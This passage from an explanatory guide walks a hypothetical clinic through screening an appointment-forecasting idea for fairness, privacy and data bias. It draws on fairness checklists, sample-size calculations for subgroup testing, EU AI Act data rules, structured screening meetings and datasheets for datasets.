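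The team first describes the system's purpose, its possible misuses, where people will use it, and how it would benefit each group. It considers whether the system should exist and, if so, whether it should use AI. Next it looks for the five kinds of harm, and considers who would gain or lose power and which benefits it would give up to reduce the harm. It then revises the idea. If it can't remove a harm, it should record the reason, plan how to deal with the harm, and "consider aborting development".

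The team then discusses the idea with experts, colleagues and members of the affected groups. Among other things, it asks whether any group would prefer that the system did not exist, and what that group would like instead. The clinic's patients who need interpreters might prefer text reminders in their own languages, which need no forecast. The team then revises the idea again or abandons it. It also reports harms from sensitive, premature or hostile uses to the organisation's leaders.

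The option to stop is an advantage over Microsoft's template, which has no box for rejecting an idea. However, the checklist does not specify how much harm is too much or who decides, so the clinic has to settle both before the meeting. Fairness criteria, including the acceptable gap, are not chosen until the second stage, "Define". For an idea like double-booking, where the choice of measure could decide the outcome, the clinic should set these criteria during the screening.

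### How researchers made the checklist

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed the checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies and describe the work in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They wanted to avoid repeating the problems that checklists had in other fields. Airline pilots had skipped or merged items that seemed redundant, sometimes with disastrous results, and surgeons had at first refused to use checklists.

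The researchers held 14 interviews while they and colleagues drafted a first version of the checklist. In two rounds of workshops, participants then marked the items that would be easy or hard to carry out and suggested changes. The researchers revised the draft after each round. In the second round, participants also reacted to storyboards that showed a checklist working well or badly in a company.

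Participants said that fairness work mostly depended on a few committed people, who risked being seen as troublemakers for slowing a project down. They hoped that a formal checklist would make it easier to raise concerns, but feared that teams would tick boxes without thinking, or find ways to meet a numerical target without making the product fairer. The researchers therefore wrote the items as prompts for discussion and set no pass marks. Most participants expected trouble getting the views of affected people, which matter a great deal for screening, because they lacked the time, money or methods.

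These are the opinions of people in technology companies who agreed to take part in a study about fairness. They are good evidence of what such staff would find usable, but the study did not test whether the checklist made any product fairer.

### Adapting the checklist

Madaio and his co-authors expected teams to adapt the checklist to their own work. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 13 practitioners from seven organisations about how they would do this. Only three had used the checklist before, so most of the answers describe what people expected to do.

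The participants found it hard to turn broad prompts into tasks. One loved the item about who gains and loses power, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it. For that item, the clinic could have the reception manager write down who can remove a flag and how a patient can request removal. For the item on consulting affected groups, somebody could ask ten patients who use interpreters what they think of both proposals.

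Several participants wanted to add the fairness items to existing reviews, such as privacy reviews, because their colleagues were tired of extra forms. The clinic may want to do the same, since its privacy officer will already be looking at the idea, but Madaio and colleagues warn that fairness may then become a minor part of privacy. Privacy and fairness need separate answers, because an algorithm that predicts costs from properly protected records could pass a privacy review and still give sick Black patients less help.

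Participants also disagreed about who should be responsible for the work. They usually expected a product manager to adapt the checklist, but were unsure who would decide that an item was complete. At the clinic, the card could name one person for each task and a different person to check the answer. Some participants thought the discussion about how to adapt the checklist was useful in itself, because it taught colleagues to notice fairness problems. The clinic would lose that benefit if one manager adapted the list alone.

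## Data-bias questions: whether the data can support the idea

Any fairness test will rely on the clinic's booking records, so the team should check them for mistakes before it builds anything. For this check, it needs only the list of fields, their definitions and some simple counts for each group of patients.

### Five questions about the records

| Source of bias | Question | Quick check | What the clinic might find |
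|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people | Who never gets into the records, or drops out when analysts clean them? | Compare each group's share of appointments with its share of registered patients; count each group before and after every filter | Patients without a fixed address vanish when analysts delete rows with no postcode |
| Uneven measurement | Do staff collect this field in the same way for everyone? | Ask who fills it in and how; count blanks and cancellations by group | Patients who need an interpreter almost never cancel |
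| Labels | Who decides that a visit was "missed", and by what rule? | Read the rule; compare the rate of missed visits between reception desks | One desk marks a patient absent after 10 minutes, another after 30 |
| Changed definitions | Has the field always meant the same thing? | Count each status code month by month and look for jumps | Text reminders began halfway through the records |
| Past unfairness | Which of the clinic's own decisions affected this record? | Compare groups on things the clinic controls, such as days of waiting | Some groups wait longer for a slot, and so miss more |

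People missing from a dataset are easy to overlook because it has no rows about them. Data from a booking system, for example, leaves out everyone who gave up trying to book. Analysts can also remove people by accident. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the makers of C4, a collection of text for training language models, filtered out documents containing "bad words". The filter was more likely to remove text in African American or Hispanic English, and models trained on the remaining text handle those kinds of English less well. The guidebook by Kawakami and colleagues includes the useful question of who should take part in decisions to leave data out.

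Uneven measurement caused the bias in the health-cost algorithm, and a cancellation line that works only in English could cause uneven measurement at the clinic. The clinic should also count how many patients in each group have no attendance history, because a new patient and a patient with perfect attendance both have no missed visits on record.

Labels depend on the instructions labelers get. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged whether tweets were offensive. Those who had first read about dialect differences were significantly less likely to mark tweets with features of African American English as offensive. At the clinic, a strict rule on lateness would most affect patients who depend on a transport service, because they don't choose when the van arrives.

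The meaning of a recorded term can change over time. In an example from child welfare, Kawakami and colleagues say a team should ask whether "reunification" has always meant returning a child to the parent. The clinic averages about 1,800 missed visits a month, and a lasting jump to 2,300 from one month to the next would probably mean that staff had started using a code differently.

Records can make past unfairness look like a fact about the person, as arrest records do. If the clinic has double-booked before, some patients may have left after a long wait, and a receptionist may have recorded them as no-shows. A model trained on those records would flag the same patients as likely no-shows, and further double-booking would make more of them leave.

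The counts can show that groups differ but not why. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that AI practitioners alone could discuss the data questions, but at the clinic the receptionists, who choose the codes, should join them. If the records already have a datasheet, it may answer several of the questions.

### Whether "missed" includes visits the clinic cancelled

The target on the clinic's card is a missed visit, defined as one where the patient neither came nor cancelled. This definition also includes visits that the clinic cancelled because a doctor fell ill or no interpreter was available, even though the patient did nothing wrong.

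The clinic's 21,600 may include such visits, depending on how staff close the booking. The team can check by counting the visits marked "cancelled by clinic" over a year. A count of zero among 120,000 appointments would suggest that staff use another code, perhaps the one for missed visits.

This mistake could account for the whole difference between groups. Patients who need an interpreter are recorded as missing 1,800 of 7,200 appointments, or 25%. If 615 of those were the clinic's own cancellations, the correct rate would be 1,185 of 6,585, or 18%, the same as the clinic's current overall rate. The clinic would then be planning to double-book these patients because it had failed to find them interpreters. The clinic can fix this by adding "and the clinic kept the appointment open" to the target, and by screening the idea again if the records can't separate missed appointments from its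 own cancellations.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

Developers of high-risk systems will have to answer similar questions by law once the postponed duties begin. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, their data practices must cover where the data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, and how the data were labelled and cleaned. Developers must also state what they assume the data measure, assess whether they have enough suitable data, and identify gaps. They must look for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as they would with repeated double-booking.

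The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and take account of the place and setting. The clinic's forecast is probably outside the high-risk class, but the article is still a useful checklist. It gives no number for "sufficiently", so each team has to decide how much data is enough.

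### How many missed visits a test needs

Suppose the clinic's analysts hold back a fifth of a year's records to test the model, and the model catches 60% of missed visits. Because the test covers only a sample, the true sensitivity could be somewhat higher or lower. The usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

Here s is the sensitivity and n is the number of missed visits in the test set, not the number of appointments. If the clinic repeated the test on many samples, a range of one margin either side of each result would contain the true sensitivity about 95% of the time.

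| Group | Missed visits in a year | In the test set | Margin | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 21,600 | 4,320 | 1.5 points | 58.5% to 61.5% |
| Interpreter patients | 1,800 | 360 | 5 points | 55% to 65% |
| Wheelchair-transport patients | 150 | 30 | 17.5 points | 42.5% to 77.5% |

For wheelchair-transport patients, the model might catch three missed visits in four or fewer than half, and the test couldn't tell the clinic which.

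The same formula, rearranged, gives the number of missed visits a test needs:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ margin²

For a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.0025, or 369 missed visits. The test set gains 30 missed visits by wheelchair-transport patients each year, so the clinic would need about 12 years of records. A margin of 10 points would need 93 missed visits, or about three years of records. In *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) suggest a margin of 5 points or less, though they call the choice subjective.

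Four assumptions lie behind these figures:

- **The guess at the sensitivity is about right.** If the team has no idea, it should use 50%, which gives the largest answer, 385.
- **The group isn't tiny.** The formula uses an approximation that Whittle and colleagues call unreliable for small samples. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which tested a similar approximation on simulated groups of 25 to 800 people, found closer agreement from about 200 upwards. Whittle and colleagues suggest adding two successes and two failures to the count. For the 30 wheelchair-transport visits this gives a range of 41% to 76%, so the correction hardly changes the conclusion here.
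- **Each missed visit is separate evidence.** If 10 patients had missed three visits each, and the model treated each patient's three visits alike, the clinic would really have 10 results and a margin of about 30 points.
- **The records are correct and resemble future appointments.** More data reduces only the error due to chance. If staff record the clinic's own cancellations as missed visits, 12 years of records will give a precise answer to the wrong question.

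Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring one. Even if the model were equally sensitive for interpreter patients and everyone else, chance could produce a gap of about 5 points in the clinic's test. A real gap of 5 points would go undetected more than half the time, so one year's test isn't enough to check a promise to keep the gap below 5 points.

Published research has the same problem. *KAISEN* (2026) examined how well tests of clinical risk models can detect a 5-point gap in sensitivity. It recommends about 8,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap, although its simulation gives 73% at that size and 88% at 12,000. These figures count patients, whereas n in the formula counts only missed visits. None of the 78 patient groups in its benchmark reached 8,000. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

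Testing the model for double-booking takes fewer years of records because false positive rates depend on kept appointments, which are more common. The test set would include 90 kept appointments a year by wheelchair-transport patients. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of them, the margin of error with one year of records would be 9 points. Narrowing it to 5 points would take just over three years of records instead of 12.

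### Small groups when building the model

Having too few records also makes the predictions less certain. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate this uncertainty before anyone collects or analyses the data. The project team lists the main predictors, describes how they are distributed among patients, and assumes a rough model. From these, it calculates a 95% range around each person's predicted risk for a given number of patients.

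Riley and colleagues applied the method to intensive care records, for a model to predict acute kidney injury. With 795 patients, the range around a prediction would average 13 percentage points wide for White patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients, so a prediction of 20% for an Asian patient could mean very little. The calculation used simplified assumptions about the model, so it is best for rough comparisons between groups and dataset sizes.

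A wide range matters only if it could change a decision. In another example, on foot ulcers in people with diabetes, a model built from 453 patients would give those with the rarest combination of risk factors a predicted risk range of 28% to 70%. Narrowing every patient's range to 10 percentage points would take 9,126 patients. The suggested threshold for preventive treatment was about 6%, so these patients would get treatment wherever their risk fell in that range, and Riley and colleagues judged 453 to be enough. The clinic could likewise ask whether its uncertainty range for a group includes the score at which it would flag a patient.

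According to the second part of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, the team can run this check even on a characteristic the model doesn't use, as long as somebody has recorded it. This suits the clinic, whose forecast uses neither language nor wheelchair use.

### What to do about a group that is too small

The clinic has four options for wheelchair-transport patients.

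Waiting 12 years to collect more data is unrealistic, and the definitions would almost certainly have changed by then. The clinic can get more from its existing records through cross-validation. Analysts split the data into five parts and build the model five times, testing it on a different part each time. Every missed visit is then tested once, which gives the group 150 tested missed visits a year instead of 30 and reduces the margin to about 8 points. Two and a half years of records would reduce it to 5.

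Three clinics of the same size could pool their results by each testing the finished model on a full year of their own records, which would give 450 missed visits by wheelchair-transport patients in total. Each clinic could share only its totals of flagged and unflagged missed visits, not patient records. But the clinics must define "missed" in the same way, and a model could work well at one clinic and badly at another. Smith and colleagues warn that more data does not always mean more diverse data. Adding clinics with few wheelchair-transport patients would help little.

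The clinic could narrow its claim by stating that it doesn't know how well the model works for this group and leaving the group out of the forecast. These patients have only about 12 appointments a week, so a receptionist could still phone before each one and offer a lift. The clinic could also rule out double-booking them.

**Stopping** is the right choice when the clinic can't test the group most at risk and can't exempt it. This clinic can exempt wheelchair-transport patients, so narrowing the claim is better here.

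### The conflict with collecting less data

The clinic can run any of these tests only if it uses the sensitive details that it left out of the forecast to protect privacy. The law contains the same tension. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) places the AI Act's original rule on such data within the conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

The clinic can reduce the conflict. It doesn't have to ask about ethnicity, because its records already show who needs an interpreter, which is more directly related to the problem. One member of staff could match this information to the test results, write down the totals for each group and delete the matched file. The clinic should not report totals for the few patients who need both an interpreter and wheelchair transport, since numbers that small might identify someone.

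Under EU law, wheelchair use is health data and so belongs to the special categories. A patient's language may reveal ethnic origin, which does too. The AI Act used to let only developers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias, under Article 10(5). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus amendment, deleted that paragraph and put a new Article 4a in its place, which already applies. It extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to those that develop or use other AI systems, such as the clinic. The use must be strictly necessary for finding and correcting biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists six further conditions:

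- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with strong security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
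- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

This permission bans access by others, so a clinic that relies on it can't send a supplier a file that marks which patients use wheelchairs and must run the comparison itself. The clinic also can't build a shared file of such records with other clinics, which is another reason for the clinics to exchange only totals.

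The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected that the proposal made it easier to use sensitive data instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users, and considered this especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities took a middle position, recommending that the use of sensitive data stay strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards (National Law Review). The final text kept the strict-necessity test and applied the same conditions to everyone, but it states that the wider permission creates no duty to look for bias. An organisation outside the high-risk class may therefore use the data to check for unfairness or not check at all.

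With 30 missed visits, a test for wheelchair-transport patients would detect only a very large gap, so the clinic would also struggle to show that using their health data is strictly necessary. The clinic doesn't need the test if it phones all of these patients and double-books none of them.

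## Holding the screening meeting and reaching a decision

The clinic now has a concept card, some simple counts from its booking records, and answers to the questions about privacy and fairness. The group meets to reach a decision using this material. People rate the idea on their own, discuss the points they disagree on most, and place the idea on a chart of risk against benefit. Then somebody writes down the decision, its conditions, who is responsible for them, and when the group will review the idea again.

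Jung and colleagues designed and tried out the steps up to the chart. The written decision is modelled on the report at the end of the Situate AI Guidebook by Kawakami and colleagues.

### Who attends

Jung and colleagues suggest a group that can judge the system's finances, technology and ethics, and whether people would use it. The clinic could invite the reception manager who proposed the idea, a receptionist, a clinician, a data analyst and the privacy officer. It should also invite a patient who needs an interpreter and another who needs wheelchair transport.

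The patients will notice things that staff don't. The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with kerb cuts, the small ramps between pavement and road. People in wheelchairs are the first to notice when a ramp is missing, but ramps also help cyclists, delivery workers and parents with pushchairs. Community advocates told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies should pay people for their time, let them take part online or in person, and tell them what came of it.

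Staff may keep quiet in front of their managers. One frontline worker in the same study thought that some social workers would find it daunting to object in a mixed group, and would prefer to meet among themselves first and send in their concerns in writing. The clinic's receptionists could do the same. The worker also wanted attendance at the meeting to be compulsory, because busy colleagues would otherwise skip it and those who volunteered wouldn't be typical of the staff.

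The meeting needs a facilitator, who should not be the manager who proposed the idea. In early trials by Jung and colleagues, groups without much structure spent an hour on a single idea.

### Naming the harms first

People can only rate a harm they have thought of. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that the clinic can copy on paper. It uses a grid with the people affected down the side and the system's possible errors along the top. Each box gets a short scenario for somebody else to finish. For example, the clinic might write, "Imagine you need an interpreter. The clinic has wrongly predicted that you won't come and has booked another patient into your slot. What happens to you?"

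The scenario has to include what the clinic does with the prediction. When the researchers left that out in early trials, people described ways to misuse the system instead of the harm it would cause. The clinic therefore needs separate scenarios for double-booking and phoning. With two actions, four kinds of people and two kinds of error, that makes 16 boxes.

The AHA! software automates the work. A language model suggests the people for the grid, and then crowd workers and a language model complete the scenarios. Buçinca and colleagues examined 4,113 harms produced this way for five uses of AI, including hiring, lending and diagnosis. The 98 crowd workers and the model, GPT-3, found similar numbers of unique harms, but the types differed, so the combined list was more varied than either list alone. Nine responsible AI professionals found harms in the combined list that they thought they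 would have missed. They also warned that the software might spare a team the difficulty of thinking up harms but leave it with the labour of reading through them.

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested whether practice with Farsight makes people better at identifying harms unaided. Farsight is a tool for people who build AI applications by writing instructions to a language model. It shows them news reports about similar systems and suggests uses, people affected and harms. In the experiment, 42 people listed the harms of an email summariser unaided. Each then practised on another product with Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser unaided. Farsight users named 2.42 more harms than before, users of the simpler version named 3.00 more, and users of the written guide named 0.14 fewer.

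Most participants had started by thinking about how the software could fail. Afterwards, more of them began with who would use it and for what. A team can do the same without any software by naming a use, then the people involved, then what could happen to each of them.

In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how technical staff explain a plan to everyone else. They put 18 practitioners into six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developer wrote plans for AI systems, and the other two separately looked for design choices that could cause harm.

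| What the reviewers had | Harmful choices found, on average |
|---|---|
| A Google document and Microsoft's guide to modelling harms | 1.9 |
| A plan in blocks, one for each stage of development, with a question about each stage | 3.7 |
| The same, plus imaginary people affected by the system, with reactions written by a language model | 5.6 |

A longer list of harms is not always better. In independent ratings, the AI LEGO tools led people to harms that were more likely but not more severe, and Farsight changed neither. The Farsight ratings are also shaky, because the raters, all experienced in responsible AI, barely agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither experiment tested whether a longer list changed a real product.

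Wu and colleagues describe their imaginary people as a starting point, not a substitute for real people. The clinic could use a language model to extend its list, but it should still invite the two patients.

Each risk on the list should be specific. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* describes a tool whose language model was instructed to keep each risk under ten words and to include how the harm happens. The instructions included "Creates bias in the system" as an example of what to avoid.

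### Rating alone, then together

Each person now privately rates the idea as high, medium or low on 15 questions. Jung and colleagues allow about five minutes per idea.

| Heading | What people rate |
|---|---|
| Would people want it? | Value to the end user; value to the payer; revenue; other value to the service; how many people would use it and how often; chance of harm to users or others |
| Can we build it? | Whether there are enough good data; how well the model must perform to be worth having; chance that bias causes frequent errors for some groups; how often errors would occur; how costly they would be; how easily bad actors could misuse it |
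| Can we afford it? | Cost to build; cost to run; chance of indirect harm to society |

People also add a few words of explanation under each heading and mark the idea as a keeper, a maybe or a showstopper. The facilitator shows everyone's answers side by side, with favourable ones in green and unfavourable ones in red, and starts the discussion where the answers differ most. Adding up the ratings would be meaningless, because a "high" is good for value but bad for cost.

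None of the 15 questions mentions privacy or regulation, though the closest ones give people's rights and security breaches as examples of what could go wrong. Participants in the study considered regulation as important as the risks on the sheet and seemed puzzled that it was missing. The clinic should add two questions: how much would the idea reveal that patients haven't chosen to tell us, and how likely is it that the law forbids the idea or requires something we can't do?

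Suppose the reception manager rates the chance of harm from double-booking as low and the receptionist rates it as high. When the facilitator asks why, the manager says she was thinking of flagged patients who miss their appointments, and the receptionist says he was thinking of flagged patients who arrive to find someone else in their slot. The group can then check the records, in which even patients who need an interpreter keep three out of four appointments.

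After the discussion, the group places the idea on a square chart, with risk increasing from left to right and benefit from bottom to top. Ideas in the top left corner are worth pursuing, and those in the bottom right should be dropped. Ideas elsewhere on the chart need more discussion or changes. A single mark may not show who carries the risk, so the clinic could add a second mark for the worst-affected group, however small.

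The clinic should rate several ideas at the same meeting. Jung and colleagues cite research showing that people rate a design higher, and criticise it less, when they see it alone. Besides phoning or double-booking flagged patients, the group could consider phoning everyone who missed their previous appointment and sending text reminders in patients' own languages, neither of which needs a model.

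### How the procedure worked in a trial

Jung and colleagues tried the procedure with 15 professionals in four teams of three or four. All had at least two years' experience developing AI products, in jobs such as design, data science and product management. The invitation didn't mention ethics, so the study was less likely to attract only people who already cared about it. Each team met online for 90 minutes and pretended to work for a company that makes educational products.

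The teams judged six ideas: a system to evaluate teachers, a career adviser, an assistant for programming students, automatic essay marking, an exam proctor that watches for cheating, and a storytelling app for children. They rated three ideas in 15 minutes, discussed them for 10, and then did the same with the other three.

All four teams put the teacher evaluation system and the exam proctor in the high-risk, low-benefit corner. They thought that the teacher system might be biased, that teachers would oppose it, and that it would cost more to run than it was worth. They gave the risk to teachers more weight than any benefit to administrators, even though teachers would neither buy nor use the system. The teams also doubted that the proctor could tell cheating from nervousness, which people from different cultures may show differently. Most teams put the career adviser and the programming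 assistant in the low-risk, high-benefit corner.

Teams agreed quickly about risk but argued much longer about benefit, often asking who would receive it. A programming assistant might save a university money while taking paid tutoring jobs away from students. An essay-marking tool would help teachers, but the school would pay for it. At the clinic, the group could score the benefits to patients and to the clinic separately, because double-booking would get very different scores on each.

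The participants also tried to rescue weak ideas. One suggested that the essay marker could show teachers sample essays for comparison instead of giving scores. Almost all such changes affected the business side of an idea, not the technology.

Jung and colleagues call the agreement between teams preliminary evidence that a formal procedure gives consistent results. But they chose ideas that ranged in risk, and drew on a public database of AI incidents for the riskiest, so the worst ideas may have been easy to spot. The study had no comparison group, and teams that simply talked for an hour might have rejected the same two ideas. Rejecting an idea is also much harder when its owner is in the room, whereas these participants were strangers judging other people's ideas, with about three minutes to discuss each one and no job or budget at stake.

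In earlier trials, students were slower than the professionals and less willing to give clear opinions. Clinic staff who are new to the procedure may be too, so the clinic should allow more time, perhaps an hour to discuss its four ideas.

### A fuller discussion with the Situate AI Guidebook

A public agency, or any team whose idea could do serious harm, may need a longer discussion than this. Kawakami and colleagues developed the Situate AI Guidebook for such discussions. Over eight months in 2022 and 2023, they worked with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven community advocates. Participants suggested questions that agencies should discuss before building a system, then commented on earlier participants' suggestions.

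The result is 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on social and legal matters, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the organisation would run the system. For one of them, the group imagines that the tool works perfectly and considers what new problems this might create. At the clinic, double-booking based on a perfect forecast would fill every slot without making anyone wait, but patients who couldn't get there would still go without care.

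The process has four stages:

1. A facilitator chooses the topics and invites suitable people.
2. The group picks its questions and discusses them. The guidebook marks a shorter set as recommended, for example 19 of the 52 on goals, and the facilitator notes any disagreements and missing information.
3. The facilitator writes a report with the recommendation, the main reasons for it, any remaining tasks, and the main counter-arguments with the group's answers to them.
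4. The agency publishes the report, invites comments at public meetings and online, and explains what it will do about them.

An early version required everyone to agree before the project could continue. Participants said this was impractical and unnecessary because people in different roles have different values, and that knowing where they disagreed was more useful. Recording counter-arguments also makes it harder for managers to say later that nobody warned them. Michigan's unemployment agency defended its fraud software against internal warnings, and a published list of objections might have made that harder.

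The four agencies planned to pilot the guidebook. The project page by Kawakami and colleagues has only a first version, marked as work in progress, and no pilot results. The evidence so far shows which questions agency staff and advocates think others overlook, but not whether discussing them leads an agency to better decisions.

### How screenings fail

Executives may overrule the group. Few participants in the trial by Jung and colleagues chose new products as part of their job. Those who did, such as product managers, said that board members and investors often overturned their decisions in favour of ambitious, risky ideas that followed market trends. Senior executives tended to believe that enough effort would solve any technical problem. These accounts come from a few people, but participants in all four teams had similar complaints. The sign of this problem is an idea that goes ahead,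 with no written reason, after the group has stopped it.

According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a paper by Jacob Metcalf and others, impact assessments need a body with the power to make developers change a system. Few clinics have such a body, but those without one can at least require whoever overrules a screening to sign the record and explain why.

A screening can also come too late. Participants from startups described having to produce a basic working product within days, and many said that problems of money, technology and ethics came up one at a time during development. One check is to compare the date of the meeting with the date of the first supplier contract or data extract. Another sign is a form that describes features as already existing, as New Zealand's GovGPT assessment did.

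A team may believe it has consulted the people affected when it hasn't. One agency leader told Kawakami and colleagues that staff used to say the community was informing their work, then realised that the people informing it weren't necessarily those their decisions affected. The guidebook is for discussions among agency staff, and its designers have left direct discussion with community members to a later version. The list of attendees will show whether somebody from each group on the concept card was there.

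Finally, a team may never reject an idea. The teams in the trial rejected two of six, but that share doesn't show what is normal because the researchers had included bad ideas on purpose. The clinic can learn more by checking what happened to weak ideas. If each one came back with the same design under a new name, such as "flexible scheduling" for double-booking, the team has only been rewording them. The clinic should also check how many of its conditions were met.

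### The clinic's decision record

This record assumes that the clinic is in the EU. Its dates and limits are invented, like the clinic's other figures.

| Entry | Decision of 14 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Present | Facilitator, reception manager, receptionist, clinician, analyst, privacy officer, two patients |
| Text reminders in patients' own languages | Go |
| Phone everyone who missed their previous appointment | Go; reception manager to log every call |
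| Double-book flagged patients | Stop. Patients who need an interpreter miss more appointments, so those who do come would get shared slots more often than other patients |
| Phone flagged patients and offer transport | Go with conditions. This allows work on existing appointment records only, and no receptionist sees a flag before the next screening |
| Conditions and owners | Privacy officer: finish the data protection impact assessment before anyone extracts records. Analyst: separate missed visits from the clinic's own cancellations, and leave sex, language and diagnosis codes out of the forecast. Reception manager: arrange interpreters for calls, and phone all patients who need wheelchair transport, whatever the forecast |
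| Findings that would end the forecasting project | The records can't separate the two kinds of visit. With the same number of calls, the forecast reaches less than 10% more of the patients who would miss a visit than the phone rule does. Sensitivity for interpreter patients is more than 5 points below that for others |
| Counter-argument from the reception manager | Phone calls won't fill every empty slot. Answer: true, and double-booking from totals, without forecasts about individuals, can come back as a separate idea |
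| Counter-argument from the analyst | A stricter threshold for interpreter patients would even out the wrong flags. Answer: the booking software would then need each patient's language, and patients who came would still have to share slots |
| Who can overrule | The clinic's director, in writing, with reasons added here |
| Review | 15 April 2027, or earlier if the target, the data or the use changes |

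The analyst can check the 5-point limit by cross-validation on a full year's records, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 2.4 points at a sensitivity of about 60%.

The clinic can stop double-booking now because the main objection is based on attendance records. Even a model that worked equally well for patients with and without interpreters would wrongly flag those with interpreters more often.

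But that objection depends on the records being accurate. If the clinic's own cancellations turn out to explain why interpreter patients seem to miss more visits, the objection no longer holds. In April, the group would then have to decide whether its other objections, such as the longer waits for patients who do come, are enough to keep double-booking stopped.

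## Datasheets for datasets: carrying the answers into the record of the data

Once the clinic's privacy officer has finished the data protection impact assessment, the analyst can copy a year of appointment records into a new file. If no datasheet is kept with that file, a colleague who finds it two years later won't know that the group rejected double-booking, or that the clinic itself may have cancelled some of the "missed" visits.

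### Where datasheets came from

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet. They took the idea from electronics, where each component has a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Filling in a datasheet should make a dataset's creators think about its risks and assumptions, and reading it should help others judge whether the data suit their task.

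The researchers posted a draft in March 2018 and revised it for about two years. They tried the questions on two well-known datasets, gave them to product teams at two large American technology companies, and asked lawyers to review them. Some of what they learned applies to any screening form. Product teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these were spread through the form than when they were grouped in their own section, so the researchers deleted that section. They also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. After the lawyers' review, they replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones, because a data team can more easily state what it did than judge whether it was lawful.

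### The seven groups of questions

The final version has 50 questions. The table paraphrases those that matter most for privacy, fairness and data bias.

| Group | Questions | Most useful for screening |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Why did somebody create the dataset, and who paid for it? |
| Composition | 15 | If it is a sample, does it represent the larger group? What is missing or wrong? Which groups of people does it identify, and how are they distributed? Could anyone identify a person, perhaps by combining it with other data? |
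| Collection process | 11 | How did the creators get the data and check them? Over what period? Did the people know and consent, and can they withdraw? Has anybody analysed how the dataset could affect them? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | What did the creators change or remove, and did they keep the raw data? |
| Uses | 5 | Could anything about the data lead to unfair treatment of a group? For which tasks are the data unsuitable? |
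| Distribution | 6 | Who outside the organisation will receive the data, and on what terms? |
| Maintenance | 7 | Who corrects errors, and how will users hear about it? How long may the organisation keep personal data? |

Nine of the questions apply only to data about people. Gebru and colleagues advise interpreting this broadly, so that even a collection of text counts if people wrote it. The clinic's file is about people even if it contains no names.

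### Reading the datasheet of somebody else's data

A team that plans to use existing data can look in the datasheet for answers to its data-bias questions. Suppose a supplier offers the clinic a model for forecasting missed appointments. The clinic can't inspect the records behind the model, but it can ask for their datasheet. The answers about composition should show how many patients in the data need an interpreter. The description of the label should show whether "missed" includes visits that the hospital cancelled. If the records date from the Covid-19 pandemic, the attendance patterns may no longer hold.

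Some answers will be missing. When Gebru and colleagues wrote a datasheet for a dataset that other people had made, they had to mark several answers as unknown. The clinic can treat an unknown as it treats "undecided" on the concept card, and make the answer a condition of going ahead. If the supplier can't find out whether its data include patients who use interpreters, the clinic should test the model on those patients before any receptionist uses it.

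A datasheet is also only the creators' account of their data. In a 2020 version of the paper, Gebru and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove what a dataset contains or establish construct validity, meaning that the data measure what they are supposed to measure. It may still give a reader enough information to see that the data don't. An accurate datasheet for the data behind the health-cost algorithm described earlier would have listed each patient's costs as the label, and a careful reader could then have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need.

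*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations add a training dataset to their registry only if it has a datasheet. A small clinic with no registry could instead forbid its analysts to train a model on any file without a datasheet.

### Reading the questions before collecting data

Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read all the questions before they collect anything, then answer each group at the matching stage. Some problems are much harder to fix later. A team can't warn people in advance once it has collected the data, and it can't recover raw data it has deleted.

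At the clinic, this reading would expose a gap in the decision record. One datasheet question is whether anyone told the people in the data about the collection, but none of the conditions set at the meeting covers telling patients. The group could have noticed this earlier, because the list of twelve privacy risks includes it. The privacy officer can still add the condition, since the analyst hasn't extracted any records yet.

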